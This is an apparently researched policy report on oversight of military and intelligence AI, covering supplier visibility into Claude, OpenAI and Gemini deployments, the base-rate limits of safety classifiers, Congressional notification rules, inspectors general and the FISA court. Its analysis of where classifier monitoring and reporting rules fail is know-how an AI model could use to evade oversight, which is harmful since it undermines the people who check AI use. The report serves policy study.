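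Anthropic's evidence deserves some weight even though it helped the company's case, because the government could have had its own engineers rebut it and did not. In February, one source told Axios that Anthropic had visibility into the Pentagon's use and was confident that users followed its policies, while a second source doubted that the company could see enough. The court's findings support the second source, unless the first meant visibility in a looser sense, such as regular conversations with Palantir.

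Anthropic might have learned of particular uses in advance through Pentagon requests for exceptions to its red lines. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get one. Nothing published shows whether they meant this as a fixed condition. The Pentagon saw the call as a demand for a role in approving operations, and a commander would understandably not want to call a company during a battle.

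### Venezuela and Iran

The American military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Nobody has said publicly what the model did there. An unnamed senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether Claude had been used, and had asked in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic flatly denied this, saying it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters.

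Michael later made a similar claim in court, probably about the same episode, involving an unnamed executive, a software vendor and an unnamed operation. The District Court could not tell from the record whether the executive had doubts about Claude's abilities, about the law or about something else. Neither side disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon the company did not object to the use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

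Anthropic either had to ask a contractor whether its model had been used in a raid, if the official's account is right, or did not ask at all, if the denial is right. Neither account suggests that the company learned anything about this from its own systems.

Less is public about Claude's use in the Iran conflict. The Decoder reports that Maven, Palantir's military platform, was used to select targets with support from Claude. It does not say what Claude contributed to any target or whether Anthropic knew at the time. Anthropic does know the general categories of military use, and has publicly listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among them. A supplier can learn these categories from sales meetings, but they are of little help in deciding whether a particular strike was within the policy.

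### OpenAI's claim to "independently verify" its limits

OpenAI says its arrangement solves this problem. The company runs the model in a cloud, retains "full discretion" over its safety stack (the technical safeguards around the model), and involves staff with security clearances. It wrote in February 2026 that this design "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". The means it lists include classifiers, which are programs that read a request or an answer and estimate whether it belongs to a forbidden category. OpenAI would run and update them itself.

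Classifiers work best when the text reveals the purpose. They would probably flag a request to monitor a named American's political activity, or a stream of commands to a weapon. A routine question about truck movements would not stand out, because it could come from a supply clerk or a strike planner, and the facts that distinguish them may be in a tasking order or a conversation that no classifier reads. Better training can reduce careless errors, but not errors caused by this missing information.

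Forbidden uses are also likely to be rare, so even an accurate classifier would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million requests are forbidden, and the classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 forbidden requests and 9,999 permitted ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 840 hours to check them all, or about five months of full-time work. OpenAI could set a stricter threshold to reduce the number of flags, but the classifier would then miss more forbidden requests. The five-minute figure also assumes that the person checking can find out what the mission was.

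That is presumably a job for the cleared staff. OpenAI promises that engineers will work alongside the government and that safety researchers will be "in the loop", but its announcement does not specify how many there will be, whether they will read prompts or whether they can halt a use. If a researcher saw a request that seemed to cross a red line, the nondisclosure agreement would prevent the researcher from telling the press, most colleagues, or any executive or director without the right access. A company that handles classified contracts must have some cleared senior managers, so the researcher could probably alert one who also needed to know. If the work belonged to a special access programme, that manager would have to be read in as well.

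The researcher could also go to the Pentagon's contracting officer or its inspector general. But an inspector general looks mainly for fraud, waste and broken laws, and might not pursue a lawful use that breached only OpenAI's own principles. A cleared manager could press the department in private or end the contract, but could not explain the full reason to an uncleared board. The staff also depend on the government for their clearances, and the engineers' daily work is to help the customer. They might still speak up, but these ties could limit how "independently" they act.

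OpenAI's third safeguard is to keep its models off edge devices, meaning computers on or near the equipment they control. OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would require models on such devices. That is true of some weapons. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a distant server, and an interceptor may have no time to wait for one. But software in the cloud could choose a fixed target, such as a building, and send its coordinates to a missile in seconds. If nobody had to approve the strike, this would be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, wherever the computer was. Keeping models in the cloud does not prevent that use, so OpenAI would have to prevent it with its contract, its classifiers or its staff.

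Cloud-only deployment rules out even less of the work that leads up to an attack. Claude reportedly supported target selection in Iran without being installed on a missile. OpenAI bid to translate spoken commands into digital instructions as part of a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. According to Axios, its bid excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. The company evidently distinguishes between such tasks by what the model does, not by where it runs.

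If OpenAI's cleared staff can read flagged requests, they have a better chance of catching a blatant breach than Anthropic had, and users who know this may be more careful. Amodei, who ran a competitor that had just lost its place at the Pentagon, went too far when he called the OpenAI arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. Outsiders cannot check how much OpenAI's staff see, because the government blacked out the "System Oversight" section when it released the contract.

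### Google's filters

Google's reported terms leave less of this power with the supplier. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Google has agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Some adjustment is reasonable because filters designed for the public can block a professional's legitimate work, as the disease agency case showed. But OpenAI says it could refuse a change it thought unsafe, whereas Google, which also has no veto over lawful operations, might struggle to justify a refusal. The unpublished clause may contain conditions, however.

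Google would at least learn from a request for an adjustment what sort of work its filter had blocked. After the change, it would no longer get even that information. The equipment may further limit what Google can see. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that Google Cloud offers an "air-gapped" appliance, a small cloud with no connection to the internet, for data at Impact Level 6. Google has said that customers can use Gemini, its main model, at that level and at Top Secret. Google's engineers elsewhere could study logs from such a machine only if someone with permission brought them the logs.

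### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A case from 2025 shows how little a supplier may know even when it owns the servers. Microsoft sold cloud storage and AI services to Israel's Ministry of Defence during the war in Gaza. After employee protests and critical press reports, the company reviewed the work with help from an outside firm, interviewing dozens of employees and reading internal documents. On 15 May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken the company's terms of service.

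In the same statement, however, Microsoft said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, and that it had no view of the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Finding nothing in such a limited review is weak evidence that no breach occurred. If a review has a 20% chance of detecting a real breach, someone who thought a breach was 50% likely should still think it about 44% likely after the review finds nothing.

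On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, had been using a separate area of Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The review had missed this. Leaked Microsoft documents indicated that about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on servers in the Netherlands. Sources from the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Microsoft said its chief executive, who had met the unit's commander in 2021, had not known what data the unit planned to store.

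Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith said the reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own business records and messages and had not read the customer's data because of the company's privacy commitments. He acknowledged that the reporters had sources with information Microsoft could not obtain. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article.

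During the first review, Microsoft already had records such as how much storage the unit used and where, but its staff seem to have needed an outside report to know which ones mattered. A developer that runs its own classified cloud could also learn something from account records and usage volumes without reading prompts. But it would be less likely to get such a report, because a source who described a classified American deployment to a newspaper would risk prison. Microsoft could act on what it learned because it ran the cloud and could turn services off, which Anthropic says it cannot do with Claude.

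### Refusing classified work, or leaving control to the state

On the day in April 2026 when Google signed its Pentagon contract, more than 600 of its employees, many from its research laboratory DeepMind, sent an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They argued that Google should stay off classified networks altogether, because secrecy would prevent even its own representatives from knowing how the military used the technology. They said Google could guarantee that it had no part in serious harm only if it rejected all classified work.

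The employees' argument is hard to fault if the goal is a guarantee for Google, since no contract or classifier offers certainty. It is much weaker as a way to protect the people a misused model might harm, because the Pentagon has agreements with seven other companies, and a supplier that leaves takes its filters, cleared staff and influence over the terms with it. The employees could reply that a safeguard nobody can check is worth little, and that a refusal by several leading developers would put real pressure on the Pentagon. But Google left Project Maven in 2018 after similar protests, and Maven continued with other suppliers.

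Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote a 25-page proposal for contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. By Turner's account in the Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal, but Google's policy staff did not address it before the company signed the contract. Turner resigned in June.

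Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified use, according to the Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Liguori, a research engineer, had been on leave since Google signed the agreement. The BBC reported other departures but gave no total. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and has channels for employees to raise concerns. The researchers knew the company well, but nothing in these reports suggests that they had seen the classified deployment, so their doubts about what Google can see are informed opinion rather than direct evidence.

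The opposing argument starts from the state's responsibility for war. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a supplier can limit what an army does without commanding it. The supplier can train a model to refuse, change it in an update or threaten to withdraw it, and officers may gradually adapt their plans to what the product allows. Wei and Shu want the state to own the rules, the logs and the final approval of every action, and to treat commercial models as replaceable parts. Their paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the design. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, objects that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses".

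This is a strong argument against giving a supplier a veto, because a company answers to its owners and a refusal at the wrong moment could get soldiers killed. It is a much weaker argument against letting the supplier see how its AI is used, because a cleared employee who reads a sample of last month's prompts does not delay or forbid anything. This access would add some risk of leaks, but the military already accepts that risk with Palantir's engineers.

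The Pentagon, however, has not distinguished between a supplier looking at how its AI is used and controlling that use. Michael's memorandum listed the executive's question about an operation among the reasons to consider Anthropic a threat, although the company had taken no action. Judge Lin ruled that asking probing questions does not make a supplier a potential adversary, but other suppliers may still have concluded that it is safer not to ask.

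Wei and Shu's design would produce better records than any supplier has now. The state's log would cover the model version, the prompts, the rules that were triggered, the human interventions and the outcome of each action, so a reader could connect a request with the strike that followed. The armed forces would hold that log instead of the supplier, so they would be keeping the records of their own conduct. Whether anyone independent read those records would depend on inspectors general and Congress.

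## What Congress and inspectors general are told

Congress and the inspectors general are the main cleared overseers outside the military chain of command. They can lawfully read prompts, legal opinions and strike records that suppliers and the public cannot. But they must first know that a programme exists, and they usually learn of it through a notice from the department that runs it.

### Who in Congress has access

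Members of Congress are not vetted as officials and soldiers are. The Federation of American Scientists, which has long tracked government secrecy, quotes an Air Force instruction under which members receive clearances automatically on election. Congressional staff need clearances and must sign nondisclosure agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service (2011). Each committee's rules determine who may see the secret material it holds.

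Each chamber of Congress has an armed services committee, which writes defence policy, and an appropriations committee, which provides the money. These four are called the "defence committees". Each chamber also has an intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that the committee in charge depends on the legal authority for an activity. Military operations usually come under Title 10 of the U.S. Code and go to the defence committees, while intelligence work usually comes under Title 50 and goes to the intelligence committees. An office working under Title 10 and another working under Title 50 could therefore ask the same model the same question about a foreign port, and different committees would oversee each use.

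Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start a special access programme until it has notified the defence committees and waited 30 days. The statute also requires annual reports with a short description of each programme, its milestones and its costs, but according to a note in the 2025 text, this requirement ended in December 2021. Members of the defence committees can normally see all of the Pentagon's special access programmes except the "waived" ones. A programme is waived when the Secretary of Defense decides that including certain information in a report would harm national security. The Secretary then gives that information only to the chairman and the senior minority member of each committee, and the statute does not mention aides. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight recipients, though the total could be twelve if it included the leaders of the two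 defence appropriations subcommittees, which the statute also lists.

The Pentagon can also restrict a programme through "alternative compensatory control measures", which are lighter than a special access programme. PolicyRisk's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures* (2026) reproduces the rules, which are similar to those for special access programmes. However, the Secretary may skip the 30-day wait if waiting would cause exceptionally grave damage, and then has ten days to notify the committees. A clause added in 2021 bars the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defence committees' access to classified programmes in their jurisdiction.

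Covert actions are government attempts to influence events abroad while hiding its role. The President may limit notice of them to the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on each of the two intelligence committees. Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the President to tell the other committee members that a restricted notice exists and describe it in general terms. Every 180 days, the President must either give those members access to the notice or explain in writing to the eight why it is still restricted. The restriction can be renewed any number of times. For sensitive intelligence work other than covert action, officials sometimes brief only the four committee leaders. No statute provides for this "Gang of Four", but the Congressional Research Service notes that the committees have reportedly accepted the practice.

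### What members may do with a secret

A member of Congress who learns of a misuse cannot freely disclose it. House members take a secrecy oath, and both chambers can investigate leaks. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on the warrantless surveillance programme. He then sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme because he could not consult staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy, and the surveillance continued.

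The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in congressional debate. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Senate intelligence committee can also vote to publish a secret, and if the President objects, the full Senate decides. These are drastic steps, and a member who takes them risks being cut out of later briefings.

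Private pressure from members of Congress can work, though. In 2004 Time magazine reported that the Bush administration had scaled back a covert plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's elections after Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, objected. Congress can also restrict a programme's funding in the classified part of a spending bill. Outsiders may never hear of such successes, so public cases probably make secret oversight look somewhat less effective than it is.

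### The deadlines, and whether AI sets them off

Several statutes require officials to notify Congress of particular events. Most of these requirements depend on the type of operation, and seldom on whether it uses AI.

| Event | Deadline | Who receives notice | Would the use of AI trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Normally before it begins | Intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Only if the AI is part of a covert action |
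| Significant intelligence activity | 14 days after the agency decides that it is reportable | Intelligence committees, sometimes only four leaders | Possibly, as a new collection technique |
| Sensitive military operation | 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees | No, but the operation itself might |
| Sensitive cyber operation | 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees | No, but the operation itself might |
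| Use of a cyber weapon | 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees | Yes, if officials class the AI tool as a weapon |
| New special access programme | 30 days before it starts | Defence committees, in less detail if waived | Only if the AI has a programme of its own |

For a covert action, the President must sign a written "finding" that the action is necessary for foreign policy and important to national security. In an emergency, the President can decide first but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. That deadline does not apply to notifying Congress. If the President gives no prior notice, the statute requires only that he or she inform the committees "in a timely fashion".

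The reporting trigger for intelligence activities comes closest to covering a new AI system. The Congressional Research Service lists examples of reportable activities from an intelligence directive, including new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier practice. But the agency decides what is reportable, and it could argue that using a model to search phone records it already holds is not collection.

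The U.S. Code's *Title 10* defines a sensitive military operation as a lethal or capture operation against specific individuals, an operation in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners, or a rescue from hostile forces. The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro targeted a specific individual, so if the armed forces conducted it under Title 10, the defence committees should have received written notice within two days. The statute does not require that notice to mention the military's use of Claude. A planned strike on an arms depot would not meet the definition, even if a model had picked the depot from a list of 20 buildings.

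From 2018 until December 2021, the definition excluded operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. The strikes at Baghuz in March 2019 therefore needed no notice under this section, although the task force had recorded them as self-defence. Today, a strike recorded as self-defence would require notice for that reason alone. This is useful because a unit that used the label to avoid slower checks would also create a record for Congress.

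The rules for cyber operations are more detailed. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires notice to Congress when an operation targets a terrorist group or a country with which the United States is not openly at war, and officials rate a listed risk as medium or high. The listed risks include collateral effects, political retaliation and unintended detection. An official can avoid the notice by rating every risk as low, unless the Secretary decides to notify Congress anyway. A separate section requires quarterly notice of the combined results of legal reviews of cyber weapons. Those reviews could cover an AI system built to break into enemy networks, but probably not a general model that helps an operator write the code.

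Congress has also begun to set reporting requirements specifically for autonomous weapons. The defence policy act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires annual reports, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Because these reports use the Pentagon's own definitions, a language model that only proposes targets would probably not appear in them.

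Officials can avoid a reporting requirement by relabelling the activity. The Pentagon may treat clandestine work before a possible conflict, such as scouting a target, as "operational preparation of the environment". The Congressional Research Service classes this as a traditional military activity, which is exempt from the rules on covert action. In a 2009 report, the House intelligence committee complained of the department's "propensity" to use the label wherever there was the slightest connection to a theoretical future operation. When the label was used, the intelligence committees heard nothing, and the defence committees could not be expected to oversee intelligence work outside their jurisdiction. The military has a good argument for some exemption, because it cannot seek a presidential finding for every reconnaissance patrol. The Assistant Secretary responsible for special operations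 must still brief the defence committees every quarter on certain clandestine preparations.

There appears to be no public count of how many notices the Pentagon sends or how many arrive on time. Known failures have mostly come to light through complaints by the committees, such as the one in the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains*. In October 2025 Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee, published letters asking for the orders behind American strikes on suspected drug boats. They pointed out that the law required the Pentagon to hand over such orders within 15 days and that it had not done so. Wicker and Reed knew what to ask for because the strikes were public, but if a deployment were secret, the committees might not realize that a notice was missing.

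### The CIA's detention programme

The CIA's secret detention of terrorism suspects is the best-documented case of how much cleared overseers depend on what a programme's officials tell them. The Senate intelligence committee reconstructed the programme's history in its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* and published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014.

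President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to capture and hold suspects on 17 September 2001. In August 2002 interrogators began to use what the agency called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. They slammed him against walls, kept him awake for days and subjected him to waterboarding, which simulates drowning. The leaders of the Senate committee first heard about the techniques in September, after the CIA had used them. The committee's chairman, Bob Graham, asked for more information that year and got no answer.

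The CIA did not brief the rest of the committee until 6 September 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then 117 of the 119 known prisoners had already entered CIA custody. According to CIA records, nobody from the agency briefed Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006. By that time interrogators had used them on 38 of the 39 prisoners who were subjected to them.

Participants later disagreed about what the early briefings had covered. Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said the CIA had told her in September 2002 that it was not using waterboarding. According to the agency's list of briefings, her session covered techniques it had already used. Graham kept a detailed daily diary, which most members do not. After checking it, he said that three of the four briefings the CIA had listed for him never took place, and that the agency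 had accepted his correction.

The committee found that much of what the CIA told it was wrong. In April 2007 the agency's director, Michael Hayden, testified that the worst injury he knew of was bruising from shackles. But CIA cables had described Abu Zubaydah becoming "completely unresponsive" during one waterboarding session. Another prisoner, Gul Rahman, had died in November 2002, probably of hypothermia, after guards left him chained and half naked on a concrete floor. Hayden told Politico in 2014 that his testimony matched what his officers had told him and what he had read in the agency's records. If so, even the director depended on what the people running the programme reported about it.

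The CIA also told Congress, the White House and the Justice Department that the techniques had produced intelligence available in no other way. The committee examined the 20 most prominent examples and judged all of them wrong in fundamental respects. One concerned the courier who eventually led the agency to Osama bin Laden. The committee found that the most accurate information any prisoner gave about the courier came from Hassan Ghul, before the CIA used the techniques on him.

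Committee staff reached these conclusions from more than six million pages of cables, emails, memos and interview transcripts. The full study, which remains classified, has more than 6,700 pages and about 38,000 footnotes. The committee began the work in 2009, after learning that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, and took more than three years to complete it. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, had urged the agency in a classified letter in February 2003 not to destroy the tapes, but it did so in 2005.

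In its June 2013 response, the CIA admitted that it had been unprepared to run a detention programme and that some of its claims had been inaccurate or imprecise. But it denied systematically and intentionally misleading anyone, and maintained that prisoners on whom it had used the techniques had provided valuable intelligence, including about the courier. It took no position on whether other methods would have produced the same information, a question it considered unanswerable.

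Six of the committee's Republicans published a dissent, objecting above all that the staff had interviewed none of the CIA officers involved. The majority answered that a criminal investigation had made interviews impractical and that the staff had used transcripts from the CIA's inspector general. But the Justice Department closed that investigation in August 2012, four months before the committee approved the study, so some interviews were probably possible. The lack of interviews weakens the findings about what officers intended. It matters much less for dates, numbers of prisoners and the contents of cables, which the staff could read. The White House is also partly to blame for how few people were told, because the law on covert action lets the President decide whether to restrict a notice.

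While the programme ran, the cleared overseers knew little beyond what its managers chose to tell them. They could establish the facts later because officers in the field had sent headquarters detailed reports, which few of them can have expected the Senate to read. Prompt logs could serve the same purpose for a military AI system if the armed forces keep them long enough and investigators get all of them. The Senate committee did not get all of the CIA's records. The agency withheld more than 9,000 documents while the White House considered whether to claim executive privilege, the President's right to keep certain deliberations from Congress.

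The CIA also controlled the building where the committee's staff worked and the computers they used. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network, and the director, John Brennan, apologised to the committee's leaders.

### Inspectors general and the GAO

An inspector general works inside a department but reports to both its head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records, interview staff and audit secret programmes without waiting to be notified of them. In principle, this fills the largest gap in congressional oversight, because an auditor who inspects a command's servers might find an AI deployment that nobody has reported.

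Under the Inspector General Act, the Secretary of Defense may forbid the inspector general to start, continue or finish an audit or investigation that needs access to operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive matters, if this is necessary to protect national security. Almost any inquiry into AI targeting would need such access. The inspector general must report any such order to the armed services and government oversight committees within 30 days, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to give them reasons. Blocking an inquiry therefore draws Congress's attention to it, which deters the Secretary from doing so. But officials can avoid this scrutiny by keeping the inspector general from learning of the programme, because no order is then needed.

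The CIA did not brief its inspector general on its detention programme until after the death of Gul Rahman, a prisoner, when it had already held at least 22 people. In May 2004 the inspector general's staff produced a highly critical review, which found that interrogators had gone beyond the methods the Justice Department had approved and that the programme's effectiveness was hard to measure. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee received the review that June, more than two years before the other members did. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, ordered a review of the inspector general's own office, a step the committee called unprecedented.

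The GAO, which surveyed the Pentagon's AI projects, has a general right to federal records, but its staff need security clearances and separate approval for access to special access programmes. It can usually sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In intelligence work, it therefore depends largely on agencies' cooperation and support from congressional committees.

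### Lawful routes for whistleblowers

Suppose a supplier's cleared engineer reads a log and concludes that an intelligence agency is using the company's model to monitor Americans illegally. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 covers contractors as well as officials, and gives the engineer a lawful way to tell Congress:

1. The engineer reports an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general. This can be a serious abuse or a violation of law involving classified information, but a difference of opinion about policy does not qualify.
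2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not pass it on, or passes on an inaccurate version, the engineer may go to the committees directly, after informing the inspector general and following the agency head's instructions on how to do so securely.

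The complaint should therefore reach Congress within about three weeks. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, withheld it after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received the complaint only because Atkinson told the committees that it existed and was being withheld, without describing its contents. Under heavy public pressure, Maguire released it to them in late September. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

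If the engineer works on an ordinary military deployment, a different law applies. It protects employees of Pentagon contractors from reprisals for reporting violations of law or abuses of authority connected with a contract to an inspector general, a member of Congress or the GAO, among others. It does not permit them to show classified material to someone without access. The engineer might tell an uncleared congressional aide that there is a problem, but could give the details only to someone with clearance. If the programme is waived, only a handful of people in Congress could lawfully hear those details.

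These laws offer little protection to someone who reports a lawful use that breaches only a supplier's policy, and none to a whistleblower who gives classified details to a journalist.

### Changes since January 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, partly because Trump could dismiss them again after giving proper notice.

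The Pentagon inspector general's office continued to work under an acting head. In December 2025 it reported that Pete Hegseth had broken department rules and created a risk to the operation by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen through Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth declined an interview and provided only some of his messages, so the investigators relied partly on the copy published by The Atlantic, whose editor had been added to the chat by mistake. The office was evidently still willing to criticise the Secretary, but it would have had much less evidence without the magazine. During the inquiry, Hegseth had told an audience of generals that he was overhauling the inspector general system and promised "no more anonymous complaints". Someone in a small secret unit would be easy to identify even from an anonymous complaint, so this change could discourage the people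 best placed to notice misuse.

Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. Congress created the board as an independent body to examine how counterterrorism programmes affect Americans' rights, and its members and staff hold clearances. The removals left it with one member, short of the three needed for a quorum, so it could not open new investigations or issue reports as a board. It could have examined an AI tool that searched Americans' data for suspected terrorists. It never had authority over ordinary military targeting, so the loss of its quorum mainly affects oversight of surveillance.

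Pentagon staff have started to write reports to Congress with AI. In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026), Emil Michael described loading the relevant papers into a model and getting a draft in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time. Another official, Jacob Glassman, recalled that a short-staffed team told him its AI-generated report was the best it had written in five years. Neither official offered an independent check of the reports' quality.

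Faster drafting could help, since the GAO counted about 1,400 mandated reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. But a model that drafts from a folder of papers will not detect what is missing from it, whereas an official who spends weeks on a report may find out by phoning other offices. Committee staff also cannot tell from a fluent text whether anyone checked it. They could ask the Pentagon to attach the source documents and name the official who verified the figures, which would use little of the time saved.

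Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027. The law firm Greenberg Traurig expects Adam Smith to chair the House Armed Services Committee and Jack Reed to chair its Senate counterpart (*Defense Readout*, 2026). Smith has said oversight will be his party's top priority on the House committee, with more public testimony from senior officials and a revived investigations subcommittee. He also wants to examine contracts with private companies, which could include the AI agreements of May 2026.

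As the senior minority members of their committees, Smith and Reed were already entitled to information about waived programmes. Because of the election, from January they can also set the agenda for hearings and lead their committees in issuing subpoenas. In July, Senator Warren, who sits on Reed's committee, could only ask for the terms of the eight agreements, but the committee could demand them once her party leads it.

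The administration may still refuse. Shortly before the election, a commentary in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, argued that Congress had done too little to oversee the Pentagon since January 2025, and that the administration had rejected or ignored some requirements in the latest defence act. It said that Congress cannot make a disobedient executive comply through statutes alone, and has to use its control of money, investigations and, in the extreme, impeachment. Control of money is probably the most practical of these for a secret AI system. The defence committees could make next year's funds for a classified network conditional on receiving a list of every model running on it, and cleared staff could check that list against the notices Congress has received.

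## The surveillance court: a secret programme with a cleared judge

The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must approve the rules for certain surveillance before agencies can lawfully begin it, whereas Congress and the inspectors general usually depend on a department to notify them. Congress created the court in 1978, as part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), after revelations that agencies had spied on civil rights activists and anti-war protesters. The judges sit in secret, read classified evidence and usually hear only from the government. They have no say over military targeting, but the government has published many of their opinions in redacted form, so the court is the best-documented test of written procedures inside secret programmes.

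### How the court supervises Section 702

Most of the recent opinions concern Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. It lets agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person, and obliges American communications companies to help. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) puts the number of targets at nearly 350,000 a year. Americans who write to a target end up in the same databases, and analysts can then search for an American by name or email address. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes how the supervision works:

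1. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit procedures for choosing targets, storing messages and searching them. A judge decides whether these comply with the statute and with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The judge does not approve individual targets.
2. Anyone who searches for an American must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence. The agency must keep a record of the search term.
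3. Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division audit those records.
4. The government must report every breach it discovers to the court.
5. The judge considers the breaches at the next annual review, and can demand changes or refuse approval.

The FBI also suspends an employee's access to the raw data after a breach until it has reviewed the case, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a summary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If an opinion interprets the law in a significant new way, the congressional committees receive the classified text within 45 days. The public waits longer. Officials did not release the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion*, dated 18 March 2025, until 12 September.

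### What the court was not told in 2009 and 2011

From 2006 the court allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a different part of FISA. The records contained numbers and times but not conversations. Before analysts could search the records with a number, an official had to find reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The NSA also kept an "alert list", which software compared with the new records every day. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers asked about the list during a visit to the agency, and within days they reported a breach to the court. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list had the required approval. For more than two years, the NSA had told the court that the numbers on the list met the reasonable-suspicion standard.

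Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He ordered the NSA to ask the court before each search, unless there was an immediate threat to life, and kept that restriction until that September. The NSA's explanation was that nobody there had understood the whole technical system. That may well be true, but an agency that does not understand its own software can mislead a judge without anyone lying. The public learned of the episode in September 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the programme.

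The second case concerned Section 702. In May 2011 the government told the court that the NSA's equipment on internet cables sometimes picked up bundles of messages in which only one might involve a target. Judge John Bates asked how many purely American messages the NSA was collecting in this way. NSA staff examined a random sample of 50,440 items from about 13 million collected over six months, and Bates estimated from it that the total could be as high as 56,000 a year. Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer, said in Senate testimony that the NSA was then collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year, so the purely American messages were a tiny share.

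Bates ruled in October 2011 that parts of the procedures violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He noted that the government had, for the third time in under three years, disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. He gave the government 30 days to fix the problem or stop that part of the collection. The NSA agreed to separate the riskiest bundles and delete material sooner, and Bates approved the revised rules in November.

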